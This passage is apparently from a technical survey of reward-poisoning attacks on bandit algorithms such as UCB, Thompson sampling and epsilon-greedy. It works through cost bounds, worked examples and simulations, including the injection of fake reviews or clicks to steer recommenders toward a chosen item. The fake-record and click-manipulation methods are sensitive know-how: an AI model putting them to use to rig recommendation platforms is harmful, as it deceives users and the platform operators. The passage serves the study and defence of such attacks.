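In round 3 both arms have one pull and the same allowance, so UCB chooses A for its higher mean. The attacker has seen only one reward from B, and the width for one observation is 0.31. The ceiling for A is therefore 0.22 − 0.62 − 0.10, or about −0.50. A's two clean rewards sum to 1.23, but their sum after the attack can be at most −1.01, so the attacker subtracts 2.24, more than five times the gap.

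Jun and colleagues saw this burst of large reward changes at the start of their simulations. The change is so large because the attacker knows very little about the target at this point and has to allow for a large error, and because it has to make up for A's opening reward, which it let through unaltered. The effect is lasting, however, since UCB won't try A again until A's index rises from −0.26 to about 0.2. Because UCB's allowance for A grows only with the square root of log t, that takes until about round 70,000 with these rewards.

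By then the attacker knows B's mean almost exactly, and A's ceiling has risen to 0.09. A's average is still far below it, near −0.50, so the next two rewards from A pass unchanged. They raise A's average, and UCB, which has pulled A only a few times in 70,000 rounds, keeps pulling it. The attacker must then subtract about 0.5 from each of A's rewards to hold the average at 0.09. UCB stops after about 84 total pulls of A, when A's allowance no longer covers the margin. At that point the total change has risen from 2.24 to about 42, nearly all of it within a hundred rounds. At round 100,000, UCB has pulled A nearly 90 times and the total change is about 45, both well within the theorem's limits of 105 pulls and a total change of 75. The oracle attack's total change with the same margin is slightly higher, at 52.

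The timing of the second burst depends heavily on B's first reward, which is random. If that reward had been 0.3 instead of 0.22, UCB would have returned to A at about round 8,000. If it had been 0.1, UCB would not have returned for almost four million rounds.

A poisoned reward of −1.58 would stand out in a system whose rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, and would be impossible in one that records clicks. Jun and colleagues say that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

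### Simulations of both attacks

Jun and colleagues tested the attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards. The target arm had mean 0, and the other arm had a positive mean, equal to the gap between the two means.

They attacked epsilon-greedy with an exploration probability of 1/t and repeated each run of 100,000 rounds 1,000 times. With σ fixed at 0.1, the average cost grew in proportion to log t, and faster for larger gaps. They then fixed the gap at 1 and varied σ to check that noise matters less as t grows. On a plot of log cost against log log t, a cost of order √(log t) gives a line of slope 1/2 and a cost of order log t gives a line of slope 1. Every curve eventually approached slope 1, and the noisier problems took longer, as the bound predicts.

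With the gap and σ both at 0.1, the attacked learner pulled the target in 9,994 of the first 10,000 rounds. The schedule accounts for about five of the other six pulls, one at the start and on average about four random ones. Without an attack, the learner pulled the target 6 times, which is more likely to be the count for a typical run than an average. In about one run in six, the better arm's first reward falls below the target's mean, and an unattacked learner can then stay with the target until it explores, occasionally for thousands of rounds. A few such runs would lift the average well above 6, though the attack's effect would still be very large.

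Against UCB, Jun and colleagues ran 100 trials of 10 million rounds with δ = 0.05. In one group of trials they fixed σ at 0.1 and varied the margin Δ_0, and a larger margin reduced the total cost. In the other they fixed Δ_0 at 0.1 and varied σ. In both groups the cost jumped near the beginning and then grew slowly, almost linearly in log t for large t. As in the run above, they attribute the jump to early changes that push the other arm's average down so far that the target has the highest index for many rounds. Later bursts like the one at round 70,000 would come at very different times across trials, so averaging would smooth them into the slow growth they report.

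In the most striking run, UCB pulled the target in all but 2 of the 10 million rounds, compared with 156 pulls without an attack. The theorem's limit is much higher, at 147 pulls of the other arm for σ = Δ_0 = 0.1. The text of the paper doesn't give the gap or the margin behind the two counts, but UCB's rule limits what they could be. An unattacked UCB learner pulls the worse of two arms about 145 times in 10 million rounds if the gap equals σ, so the gap was probably close to σ. The count of 2 helps to estimate the margin, because it means that UCB never returned to the other arm after the first altered reward. For σ = 0.1, the table compares the theorem's limit with the round in which UCB would return if the target's first reward equaled its mean.

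| Margin Δ_0 | Theorem's limit on pulls in 10 million rounds | Round of the third pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 582 | about 29,000 |
| 0.1 | 147 | about 130,000 |
| 0.2 | 38 | about 3.8 million |
| 0.3 | 18 | about 180 million |

With a margin of 0.1, UCB would normally return to the other arm long before the end of the run, and would then pull it almost as often as the theorem allows. The count of 2 therefore fits a margin above roughly 0.23, or less noise. For σ = Δ_0 = 0.1, the limit of 147 is close to what a typical run would produce, so the two results together don't show that the theorem overstates the pulls by a factor of 70. The limit is much looser at larger margins, because it doesn't reflect that a single early change can keep UCB off the other arm for the whole run.

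### ACE compared with the tailored attacks

The details of the two attacks help explain why, in Liu and Shroff's simulations, ACE changed the rewards by only slightly more in total than the attack tailored to epsilon-greedy, but by much more than the attack tailored to UCB. Liu and Shroff tried several values for the gap. For the attack on UCB, they set Δ_0 equal to σ, as Jun and colleagues suggest for an attacker who doesn't know the horizon.

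One would expect a small difference for epsilon-greedy. The learner explores with probability 1/t, so under either attack it pulls the other arm about six times in 100,000 rounds. Both attackers have to close the gap on each of these pulls, which takes a total change of about 6 if the gap is 1. ACE also adds the current confidence widths each time, and over six pulls the other arm's widths alone add about 1.3. The tailored attack allows for uncertainty too, but if it changes early rewards by more than it needs to, it can subtract the excess from later changes.

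Against UCB, the choice of attack also affects how many times the learner pulls the other arm. In the tailored attack, a single change lowers the average of the other arm's first two rewards to more than 0.7 below the target arm's average. With a gap of 1, the attack cost of this change is about 3.5, and by the calculation behind the table, UCB then never pulls the other arm again in roughly half of all runs. ACE lowers each reward separately, by the estimated gap plus widths that soon become small. UCB therefore pulls the other arm again much sooner and more often, and each pull adds at least the full gap to the attack cost. After four such pulls, ACE's attack cost exceeds that of the tailored attack in the runs where UCB never returns to the other arm.

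The size of ACE's disadvantage probably depends on when the experiment stopped. With Δ_0 = σ = 0.1, UCB typically returns to the other arm at about round 130,000, shortly after Liu and Shroff's runs ended. If they had continued to a million rounds, the tailored attack would have had to poison the rewards of about a hundred more pulls in most runs. An attacker could postpone those pulls by choosing a larger Δ_0, a parameter ACE lacks.

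## The least an attack can cost against UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy

UCB pulls a poisoned arm again once the arm's uncertainty bonus has grown enough to close the gap in averages. If the attacker lowers the arm's average far enough at the start, this doesn't happen before play ends. The total change to the rewards then grows as √(log T), and no attack on UCB can achieve slower growth. The same rate holds for Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy requires a larger total change in the long run, of order log T, because it keeps trying arms at random whatever their averages are.

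### Why a large early change is cheapest against UCB

Take arms A and B again, with means of 0.6 and 0.2, σ = 0.1 and B as the target. Suppose UCB has pulled A N times and the attacker wants no further pulls of A before round T. If we ignore noise and B's own small allowance, A's average must lie at least 3σ·√(log T / N) below B's. Lowering an average of N rewards by some amount takes N times that amount in total, so the attacker has to remove

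N · gap + 3σ·√(N · log T)

Both terms grow with N. The attacker should therefore shut A out after as few pulls as possible, even though each change must then be larger. For T = 100,000:

| Pulls of A before UCB stops | Required distance below B's average | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 7.2 |
| 104 | 0.10 | 52 |

The first row is the minimum attack cost, because UCB pulls every arm once at the start. It equals the gap plus 3σ·√(log T). The last row is the cost of the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1. Increasing the number of rounds from 100,000 to 10 million raises the minimum from 1.4 to 1.6 and the cost of the oracle attack from 52 to about 73.

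The minimum attack cost barely changes because an arm's allowance grows slowly between pulls. If A's average is a distance d below B's after N pulls of A, UCB does not pull A again until about round exp(N·d²/9σ²). Doubling d raises that round number to its fourth power. Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this as a lemma that allows for noise in both averages, and base their fake-data attacks on it.

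In Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, an attacker who knows the horizon gets this √(log T) rate by setting the margin Δ_0 to the order of σ·√(log T), and widening the margin further does not reduce the cost. The reward gaps still contribute to the cost, but their contribution does not grow with T because the learner pulls each non-target arm only a bounded number of times.

This doesn't work if the attacker doesn't know the horizon T, because UCB eventually pulls the arm again under any fixed margin, and the number of pulls then grows like log T. Jun and colleagues left open whether such an attacker could do as well as one who knows T.

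### A margin that grows with each pull

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that it can, apart from a factor of log log T. (The final text, published in 2024, also covers Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy.) The attacker widens the margin every time the learner pulls the arm. After each pull of a non-target arm a, the attacker makes the smallest change that gives

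m_a(t) ≤ m_target(t) − 2β(N_target(t)) − 3σ·exp(N_a(t))

As before, m is a poisoned average and β is the confidence width. The margin is 3σeⁿ after the n-th pull. Zuo assumes for convenience that the learner pulls the target first, and the attacker alters the other arms' rewards from their first pull. Jun and colleagues leave those first rewards unaltered.

To prove that UCB rarely returns to arm a, fix a round t and let n be the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. Suppose that n is at least ½·log log t.

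1. Then eⁿ is at least √(log t), so the margin is at least 3σ·√(log t).
2. The arm's allowance in any round up to t is at most 3σ·√(log t / n), which is no larger than the margin.
3. The target's average may have fallen since the last change, but by less than the 2β that the attacker set aside for this.
4. The arm's index is therefore below the target's average, and so below the target's index, and UCB does not pull the arm.

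By round t, each non-target arm has had at most ½·log log t pulls, rounded up. This bound is two pulls at 10 million rounds and doesn't reach three until about round 5 × 10²³.

The difference is even larger for A and B. Suppose the first rewards equal the means and δ = 0.05. The attacker has seen one reward from B, so 2β is 0.62, and the first margin is 0.82. The attacker must bring A's average down to 0.20 − 0.62 − 0.82 = −1.24 or lower, so it subtracts 1.84 from A's first reward of 0.60. UCB then does not try A again until about round 10 billion. By comparison, in the earlier hand-worked run of Jun and colleagues' attack with Δ_0 = 0.1, the total change had reached about 45 by round 100,000.

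The attacker can choose the base of the exponential. With a margin of 3σ·1.1ⁿ, the same proof gives at most log₁.₁ √(log t) pulls, which is 15 in 10 million rounds. The early margins are smaller, but the attacker has to close the reward gap on more pulls. The growth rate stays the same apart from factors of log log T.

To bound the cost, Zuo adds up the changes on one arm. If the learner has pulled it N times by round T, the total is at most

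N · (gap + 4β(N) + 3eσ·√(log T))

The factor e appears because rounding up the number of pulls can push the exponent one step too far. Since N is at most about ½·log log T, the cost over all arms is of the order of

Kσ·√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i

apart from factors of log log T. With probability at least 1 − δ this holds for every horizon at once, so the attacker never has to guess when play will end.

### Why no attack on UCB can do better

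Zuo's lower bound concerns two arms with normally distributed rewards and a sufficiently large T. If the attacker spends less than

gap + 0.22σ·√(log T) − 1

then with probability 0.9 UCB pulls the better arm in more than one round in 26, and the attack has failed.

Suppose instead that UCB pulls A in at most one round in 26. The last round in which it pulls B then falls in the second half of play, and in that round B's index is at least as high as A's. B has had at least 25 times as many pulls as A, so its allowance is at most a fifth of A's, and its average must exceed A's by at least four-fifths of A's allowance. Noise in the clean rewards can account for some of this difference, but the proof shows that it can't account for all of it. The attacker must have created the rest, in addition to reversing the original gap. The total change to the rewards needed for this is smallest when A has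 had a single pull, and even then it grows as σ·√(log T). Raising B's rewards instead wouldn't reduce the total, because B has had more pulls and the same total change moves its average less.

The theorem establishes the rate at which the minimum attack cost grows, but it is a poor guide to the size of that cost. For A and B, the theorem's expression is negative at any realistic horizon, and its constant is 0.22 where the noise-free calculation above gives 3. One step of the printed proof also subtracts a fifth of 3σ from 3σ and gets 2.8σ instead of 2.4σ. Correcting this does not change the rate, because the smaller figure matters only if A has been pulled a very large number of times, and in that case the attack cost of closing the gap alone is far more than √(log T).

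The lower bound holds even for an attacker who knows T. Zuo suggests that the remaining factor of log log T arises because the attacker does not know T.

### Why epsilon-greedy costs more in the long run

Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker could also drive A's average far down with one huge early change. But the learner would still explore A about c·log T times when the exploration probability is 2c/t, and every unaltered reward would pull the average back up. Keeping A's average below B's after N pulls of A requires a total change of about N times the gap, however the attacker spreads it over time. The attacker can keep N small against UCB by widening the margin, but not against epsilon-greedy, where the exploration schedule determines N.

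Zuo uses this to prove a lower bound on the attack cost. For two arms and a sufficiently large T, if the attack cost is at most c·gap·(log T)/6, then with probability 0.8 the learner pulls the better arm in more than a quarter of all rounds.

1. With high probability, the learner explores each arm between ½·c·log T and 2c·log T times.
2. If it pulls B in at least three quarters of the rounds, its last exploiting pull of B comes in the second half of play. Exploration alone is far too rare to account for all the later pulls.
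3. At that moment B has the higher poisoned average, so the attacker has closed the gap over at least ½·c·log T pulls of A.
4. Noise in the clean averages can have done at most two thirds of this work once T is large. The attacker must have paid for the remaining third, which gives the factor of 1/6.

This matches the growth rate of Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy, so that attack is essentially the best possible.

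In some problems, attacking epsilon-greedy requires less total reward change than attacking UCB, even though the amount grows faster with the number of rounds T. With σ = 0.1, c = 1 and T = 100,000, closing the gap against epsilon-greedy requires a total change of about 12 times the gap, while the minimum for UCB is the gap plus 1.02. Epsilon-greedy therefore requires less when the gap is below about 0.09. For any fixed gap, its logarithmic growth means it requires more than UCB once T is large enough.

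### Thompson sampling

Zuo's Thompson sampling learner pulls each arm once, then samples from normal posteriors with variance 1/N instead of σ²/N, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. After one pull, the samples therefore have a standard deviation of 1 even if the rewards have almost no noise.

A draw in Thompson sampling can land anywhere, so the attacker can never rule out a pull of A. But the chance that a draw lands m above its centre falls off roughly as exp(−m²/2). Over T rounds, a distance of about √(2·log T) is enough to make such draws rare, and for a million rounds that is only 5.3. Thompson sampling is therefore vulnerable in the same way as UCB, because a large change after the first pull keeps the learner away from A for a very long time.

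The attack has the same form as the one on UCB, with two different terms at the end:

m_a(t) ≤ m_target(t) − 2β(N_target(t)) − 4·exp(N_a(t)) − √(8·log(π²K/3δ))

To see where these terms come from, let

ζ(t) = √(2·log(π²Kt²/3δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every draw in every round t lies within ζ(t) of its centre. The learner can then choose arm a over the target only if their centres are less than 2ζ(t) apart. Splitting the logarithm shows that 2ζ(t) is at most 4·√(log t) plus the final square root in the attack. That square root doesn't change over time, so the attacker includes it in full. The exponential term is at least 4·√(log t) once the learner has pulled the arm ½·log log t times, as with UCB.

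The limit on pulls is therefore the same, and it holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ because the draws can now fail as well as the averages. The total cost is at most of the order of

K·√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i + K(σ + 1)·√(log(K/δ))

again apart from factors of log log T.

The lower bound holds because early pulls of A, the arm with the higher mean, dilute the attack and make later pulls of A more likely. Suppose the only other arm is B, and the attacker spends at most the gap between their means plus 0.1·√(log T). Even if it spends everything on A's first reward, A's centre sits only about 0.1·√(log T) below B's. The chance of drawing A in any round is then at least T^(−0.1), which shrinks slowly as T grows. Between rounds T/5 and T/2, the learner pulls A at least T^0.8 times. Spread over that many rewards, the attacker's budget has almost no effect on A's average, so in the second half of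 play the learner pulls A with probability above 0.4 in each round. Zuo concludes that for large T the learner pulls A in more than a tenth of all rounds, with probability about 0.8.

### Simulated costs

Zuo ran both attacks for a million rounds on two arms with normal rewards, using Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB as a baseline. These are the total changes at the extremes of the range tested:

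| σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

No run of Zuo's attacks had more than two pulls of the non-target arm and, judging by the costs, there was usually just one. With δ = 0.05, altering a single reward against UCB should cost about the gap plus 14.4σ, and all four UCB figures are close to that. The cost of attacking UCB is nearly proportional to σ because UCB's allowance scales with σ. The cost of attacking Thompson sampling includes a large fixed amount from its posterior variance, so it is higher than UCB's at σ = 0.1 and lower at σ = 2.

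The Thompson sampling figures fit a constant of 2.9 in front of the exponential and √4 in place of √8, both slightly smaller than in the attack as stated. One step of the paper's cost proof also uses these smaller constants. With the stated constants, the first row would be about 18.

The comparison with the baseline somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage. The baseline figures are consistent with a margin of Δ_0 = σ, the choice for an attacker who does not know the horizon T. If the baseline attacker had known T and set Δ_0 to σ·√(log T), the attack costs in the first two rows would have been roughly 2 and 6 by the same calculation. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the wider margin, which Zuo's schedule lets the attacker use without knowing T.

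All of these attacks depend on a single enormous change to a reward. Zeng and colleagues (2026) list Zuo's attack among those that need unbounded rewards. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) shows that a learner who checks each arm's rewards for consistency can often detect an attack that succeeds against UCB.

### The three learners compared

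The upper bounds omit factors of log log T, and the lower bounds are for two arms and large T. All the bounds are for the standard attacker, who can change a reward by any amount.

| Learner | Upper bound on the least cost | Lower bound | Cause of vulnerability | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Kσ·√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i | gap + 0.22σ·√(log T) − 1 | The allowance grows too slowly to offset a large early change | σ, K and the index formula |
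| Thompson sampling | K·√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i + K(σ + 1)·√(log(K/δ)) | gap + 0.1·√(log T) | Draws far from a poisoned centre are rare | σ, K and the posterior variance |
| Epsilon-greedy | (Σ_i Δ_i)·log T + σK·√(log T) | c·gap·(log T)/6 | Exploitation follows the poisoned averages | σ and K |

None of the attackers needs the mean rewards or the horizon.

Randomisation by itself gives a learner little protection. Thompson sampling chooses arms randomly in every round, yet an attacker can manipulate it with as little reward corruption as deterministic UCB, because the poisoned averages determine how likely it is to choose each arm. *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits* therefore replaces the posteriors with pseudo-posteriors that are harder for an attacker to manipulate.

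Epsilon-greedy's exploration raises the attack cost because it ignores the rewards, but it also raises the learner's regret. With two arms, the learner explores both equally often. Without an attack, it explores the worse arm about c·log T times and loses the gap each time. Under attack, it explores the better arm about c·log T times, and the attacker lowers the reward by the gap each time to make that arm look worse. More exploration therefore increases both the regret without an attack and the attack cost.

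## Attackers with bounded rewards, injected records or no view of the learner's choices

The attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling that need the least total corruption lower a single reward so far that the learner avoids an arm for millions of rounds. Such a reward is impossible on a site that records each click as 0 or 1. An attacker may also be unable to rewrite genuine feedback or see which arm the learner pulled. Under any one of these limits, attacks on UCB can still succeed with total corruption of order log T, but only if the target arm's mean is far enough above the lowest possible reward.

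### Rewards between 0 and 1

Suppose articles A and B have click rates of 60% and 20%, the attacker wants the learner to choose B, and T = 100,000. The learner is the version of UCB that Rangi and colleagues analyse, which adds an allowance of √(8·log t / N_i) to each article's average reward. If we ignore noise, an attacker who can choose any reward keeps UCB away from A by lowering A's first reward by about 10. When rewards must be 0 or 1, the attacker can only change A's clicks to 0. UCB then returns to A until A's allowance falls below B's average reward plus its allowance, which takes about 1,700 pulls of A. About 1,000 of those pulls produce a click that the attacker must erase, so the total change in reward is about 1,000.

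Rangi and colleagues prove that every attacker of UCB must corrupt the rewards more when rewards are bounded. Their proof starts from the fact that UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, even one that an attacker designed. This holds once t/(log t)² is at least 36K², where K is the number of arms, which happens at about round 13,000 with two arms and about round 650,000 with ten.

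This is because every arm's average must stay between 0 and 1. If UCB had pulled A only 11 times by round 100,000, A's allowance would be 2.9, and the averages could not differ by enough to offset it. The guarantee of log(t/2) pulls, which is 11 here, is conservative, because even with A's average at 0 and B's at 1, UCB would keep returning to A until it had pulled A nearly 90 times.

An attacker with a small budget therefore has to spread it over many pulls. If the best arm has at least log(T/2) pulls, a total change of C moves its average by at most C/log(T/2). This shift tends to zero if C grows more slowly than log T, so it eventually becomes too small to hide the arm's true advantage. Rangi and colleagues prove that UCB's regret grows more slowly than T if the total change is at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, the budget is √(log T) and the regret is at most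 of order √T for large T. This budget is enough for an attack when rewards are unbounded, but not when they are bounded. The theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the budget in every run, and a corollary extends it to budgets that hold only on average.

Replacing every non-target reward with 0 requires a total change of at most the order of (K − 1)·log T/μ_target², so the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in T. Only the upper bound depends on the target's mean, so the theorem leaves open whether the total change of 1,000 in the example is close to the minimum. The theorem also applies only to UCB, and attacking other learners with logarithmic regret might take a smaller total change. It covers attackers who want an inferior arm pulled in almost every round, because that outcome always causes linear regret.

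### Adding fake records

In the 2025 paper by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker can only insert fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward between r_min and r_max. The learner treats each fake record as genuine, so it updates the arm's average reward, adds one to the arm's count and moves on to the next round. Only genuine pulls of the target arm count towards the attack's success.

Against UCB, a bad fake review of a competitor lowers the competitor's average and raises its count, which shrinks the exploration bonus that would otherwise lead UCB to try it again. When an attacker alters rewards instead, the count rises only when the learner pulls the arm.

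Zeng and colleagues' basic attack, Simultaneous Injection, deals with each non-target arm i once.

1. The attacker waits until the arm has N = log T/δ₀² pulls, rounded up, where δ₀ is a parameter that the attacker chooses.
2. It computes a ceiling ℓ = m_target − 2β(N_target) − 3σδ₀ from the target's average and confidence width.
3. It injects n = N·(m_i − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min) records with the lowest possible reward, again rounded up.

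The number of fake records in the last step brings the average of the N genuine and n fake records down to ℓ. With high probability, UCB does not pull an arm at or below the ceiling again until round exp(N·δ₀²). The waiting time in the first step ensures that this round is T or later.

In one example, two articles have click rates of 90% and 80%, the second is the target, and there are a million rounds, with σ = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.2. The attacker waits until the better article has been shown 346 times. By then UCB has shown the target about 150 times, so 2β is 0.44 and the ceiling is 0.80 − 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.06. Lowering the better article's average from 0.90 to 0.06 takes about 4,900 fake records without a click, or 14 for each genuine record. The fake records amount to only 0.5% of all rounds, but a platform that looked at this one article would have good reason to be suspicious.

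The attacker needs most of the fake records because it is unsure of the target's click rate. If it knew both rates and noise did not matter, about 200 fake records would keep UCB away for the whole run. If the target had a click rate of 70%, the ceiling would be below 0 and no number of fake records would suffice at that moment. The attacker can raise the ceiling by choosing a smaller δ₀, but it must then wait longer, and an unattacked UCB learner rarely pulls an inferior target, which leaves the attacker few samples for estimating the target's mean.

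The attacker can give some of the fake records more than the lowest reward so that they look more natural, but it then needs more records. The average reward of the batch must still stay below the ceiling.

### Spreading the records over time

A burst of one-star reviews may trigger a platform's anomaly detection, so Zeng and colleagues also consider an attacker who can add at most f records per arm at a time and must then pause. In their second attack, Periodic Bounded Injection, the attacker computes the total number of records as before but delivers them in batches, choosing the pause so that UCB does not return to the arm before the next batch arrives.

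The pause can be long because UCB takes exponentially longer to return to the arm as its count grows. But the calculation assumes that the first batch pushes the arm's index below a cautious estimate of the target's average. In the example above, a first batch of ten zeros would lower the better article's average only from 0.90 to 0.87. UCB would keep showing it, so the attacker couldn't use the schedule. For the schedule to work, the first batch would need more than 500 zeros.

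### Guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling

For both attacks on UCB, Zeng and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the number of fake records for arm i is at most of the order of

(Δ_i + 4β(1) + 3σδ₀) / (μ_target − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀ − r_min) · log T/δ₀²

where Δ_i is the reward gap. The number of rounds lost to non-target arms is also of order log T. The denominator must be positive, so the lowest fake reward has to lie far below the target's mean.

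Clicks cannot meet this condition. β(1) is the confidence width after a single observation, which is 1.8 for ten arms with σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. With δ₀ = 0.2, the target's mean would have to be at least 5.7 above the lowest reward, but clicks span a range of 1. The theorem as stated applies to feedback whose range is wide compared with its noise. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough in practice, namely that the ceiling is above r_min when the attacker injects the records. The attack in the example met this weaker condition by a small margin.

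Against Thompson sampling, the attacker uses the same two schedules with a lower ceiling, because it must also allow for unlucky draws from the posteriors. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the number of fake records again depends on log T/δ₀². For Simultaneous Injection, the theorem requires the lowest reward to be more than 2·√(log T) below the target's mean, which is a distance of 7.4 at a million rounds. This distance grows with T, so no fixed range of rewards is wide enough at every horizon. The requirement assumes the worst case, in which the learner has pulled the target only once. After many pulls, the target's posterior is narrow and the ceiling is much closer to the target's average.

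The same approach extends to any learner that pulls an arm at most B more times while the arm's average stays below the best. The attacker injects enough records to outweigh both the arm's genuine history and those B future pulls. For epsilon-greedy, B is the expected number of remaining random pulls plus an allowance for chance. Against UCB, the attacker needs no extra records to offset future pulls, because a low enough ceiling prevents them.

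### Experiments with fake records

Zeng and colleagues simulated UCB on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They converted the ratings to likes and dislikes, drew random rewards at each film's average rate and made the least popular film the target. With σ = 0.5, δ₀ = 0.2, batches of at most ten records and a million rounds, both attacks made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. The waiting period accounts for roughly the remaining 0.32%, since each of the other nine films needs 346 pulls before the attacker acts.

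For comparison, they injected the same number of fake records with the same rewards at random times. UCB chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds. At a random time in a long run, the best film usually already has so many genuine ratings that a few fake ones make no difference.

Thompson sampling was tested on ten arms with normally distributed rewards, means from 0.45 to 0.90 and σ = 0.05. Both attacks made it choose the worst arm 99.99% of the time with an average of 17.65 fake records in a million rounds. When the fake records were injected at random times, it chose that arm only 0.01% of the time.

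These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of using plausible feedback. The paper does not give the lowest fake reward in either experiment, but its formulas imply values far outside the genuine range. In the Thompson sampling runs, the attacker added about two fake records to the 14 genuine ones of each non-target arm. The genuine rewards of those arms averaged about 0.7, and the attack had to bring each arm's average down to a ceiling of about −1.8 or lower. Two records can lower the average that far only if their rewards are around −19 or lower.

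The UCB runs have the same problem. Zeng and colleagues report that every batch schedule was feasible, which means the first ten records put an arm's index below the target's. Ten zeros added to 346 genuine ratings lower the average by less than 3%, so the fake rewards were probably well below 0. If both experiments followed the published formulas, they show that a few well-timed records can control these learners when the fake rewards can be extreme, but not how many fake dislikes or one-star reviews would be needed for the same result.

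### Targets close to the lowest reward

When the target's mean is at the bottom of the reward range, the attacker must promote the target as well as push its competitors down. Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculated what this requires against UCB when the attacker injects all records before deployment. Genuine ratings dilute the fake top ratings during play, so after T rounds, n fake top ratings raise the target's average only about R·n/T above the minimum, where R is the width of the reward range.

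A small lead for the target means that each competitor needs many records to shrink its allowance. Even if all its rewards are at the minimum, its allowance falls below a lead of ρ only after 9σ²·log T/ρ² records. Substituting R·n/T for ρ gives a total of roughly

n + (K − 1)·9σ²·T²·log T / (R²·n²)

The total is lowest when two thirds of the records promote the target, and it is then of order T^(2/3)·(K·log T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that, apart from lower-order terms, no attack can achieve a lower total if it makes UCB choose the target in every round after deployment.

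With two arms, clicks as rewards, σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 59,000 fake records, of which about 40,000 are clicks on the target. For a target with a click rate of 20%, a similar calculation gives fewer than 800, none of which need to be clicks on the target. An item that almost nobody likes is therefore much harder to promote than one that is second-best. The number of fake records needed still grows more slowly than T, so bounded rewards make the attack harder but do not rule it out.

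### Attacking without seeing the learner's choices

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2021), consider a weak attacker, who must fix the rewards of all arms before the learner chooses one. The attacker therefore cannot wait to see whether the learner pulls a non-target arm before lowering that arm's reward. For UCB this hardly matters in principle, since an attacker who knows the rule and the past rewards can predict the next pull. But if the learner chooses at random, an attacker who used the earlier strategies without seeing the choice would have to corrupt every round. Xu and colleagues count a round as corrupted if the attacker changes any arm's reward, even if the learner pulls another arm.

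Their attack has three phases, and the attacker needs to choose only the lengths C₁ and C₂ of the first two.

1. For C₁ rounds, every arm pays 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner tries them about equally often and collects many zeros from the best arm.
2. For C₂ rounds, the target pays 1 and every other arm pays 0.
3. The attacker stops, and all later rewards are genuine.

In the first phase, the attacker also sets the target arm's rewards to zero. Attackers who can see the pulls leave those rewards alone, but here zeroing them keeps the learner trying the other arms long enough to record a convincing number of zeros from each.

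Xu and colleagues simulated the attack on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with the second arm as the target. Against UCB they set C₁ = 34 and C₂ = 66. Their UCB uses an allowance of √(log T / N_i), with the horizon T in place of the current round, so the index of an unpulled arm stays fixed. After 34 rounds the better arm has 17 rewards, all zero, so its index is √(10.8/17), just under 0.80. The second phase then lifts the target's average to about 0.8, and genuine rewards keep it there. The better arm's index therefore stays slightly below the target's for the rest of play.

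In general, each arm needs about log T/μ_target² zeros before its allowance drops below the target's mean. The learner divides the first phase among K arms, so the attacker must corrupt about K times as many rounds. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitable phase lengths, the number of corrupted rounds is of order K·log T/μ_target² for UCB. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the learner pulls the target in all but O(K·log T/μ_target²) rounds. They obtain the same order for Thompson sampling with clicks as rewards.

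The bound is almost the same for an attacker who sees the pulls and replaces non-target rewards with 0. In the simulated problem, though, that attacker would have to alter only about 17 rounds, while the blind one corrupted 100, or 0.2% of the run. After the blind attack, UCB almost never pulled the better arm, and Thompson sampling behaved the same way with the same number of corrupted rounds.

The attack on epsilon-greedy needed 300 corrupted rounds. With a fixed exploration rate ε, the initial zeros must outweigh the genuine rewards from all later random pulls of the better arm, so the number of corrupted rounds is of order Tε/μ_target + K, up to logarithmic factors. If ε = T^(−1/3), this becomes T^(2/3)/μ_target + K.

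According to Xu and colleagues, a learner is vulnerable because it bases its decisions only on each arm's empirical mean and number of pulls. They call such a learner mean-based if a higher average never makes it less likely to pull an arm, and more pulls never make it more likely to pull an arm that looks inferior. UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all qualify. Such a learner keeps no record of when rewards arrived, so 17 zeros in a row at the start count the same as 17 zeros scattered over the whole run.

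Xu and colleagues prove that for every mean-based learner with sublinear regret there is some problem in which a blind attacker causes linear regret by corrupting o(T) rounds. The proof compares a problem with the full attack, one with corruption only in the first rounds and one with no corruption. A learner that does well in the last two must fail in the first. This result is broad, but it is weaker than those for the three named algorithms because it guarantees only that such a problem exists. The argument does not apply to EXP3, which is not mean-based, because EXP3's regret guarantee already covers rewards that an adversary fixes in advance.

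The attacker also has to know the target's mean to set the two phases. Xu and colleagues offer a version that estimates the mean during the first phase, but its stopping rule uses the number of times the learner has pulled the target, which an attacker who cannot see the learner's choices would not know. Their proof gives a lower bound of t/K − √(t·log T) on this count, which the attacker could probably use instead.

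### Simulated learners and real platforms

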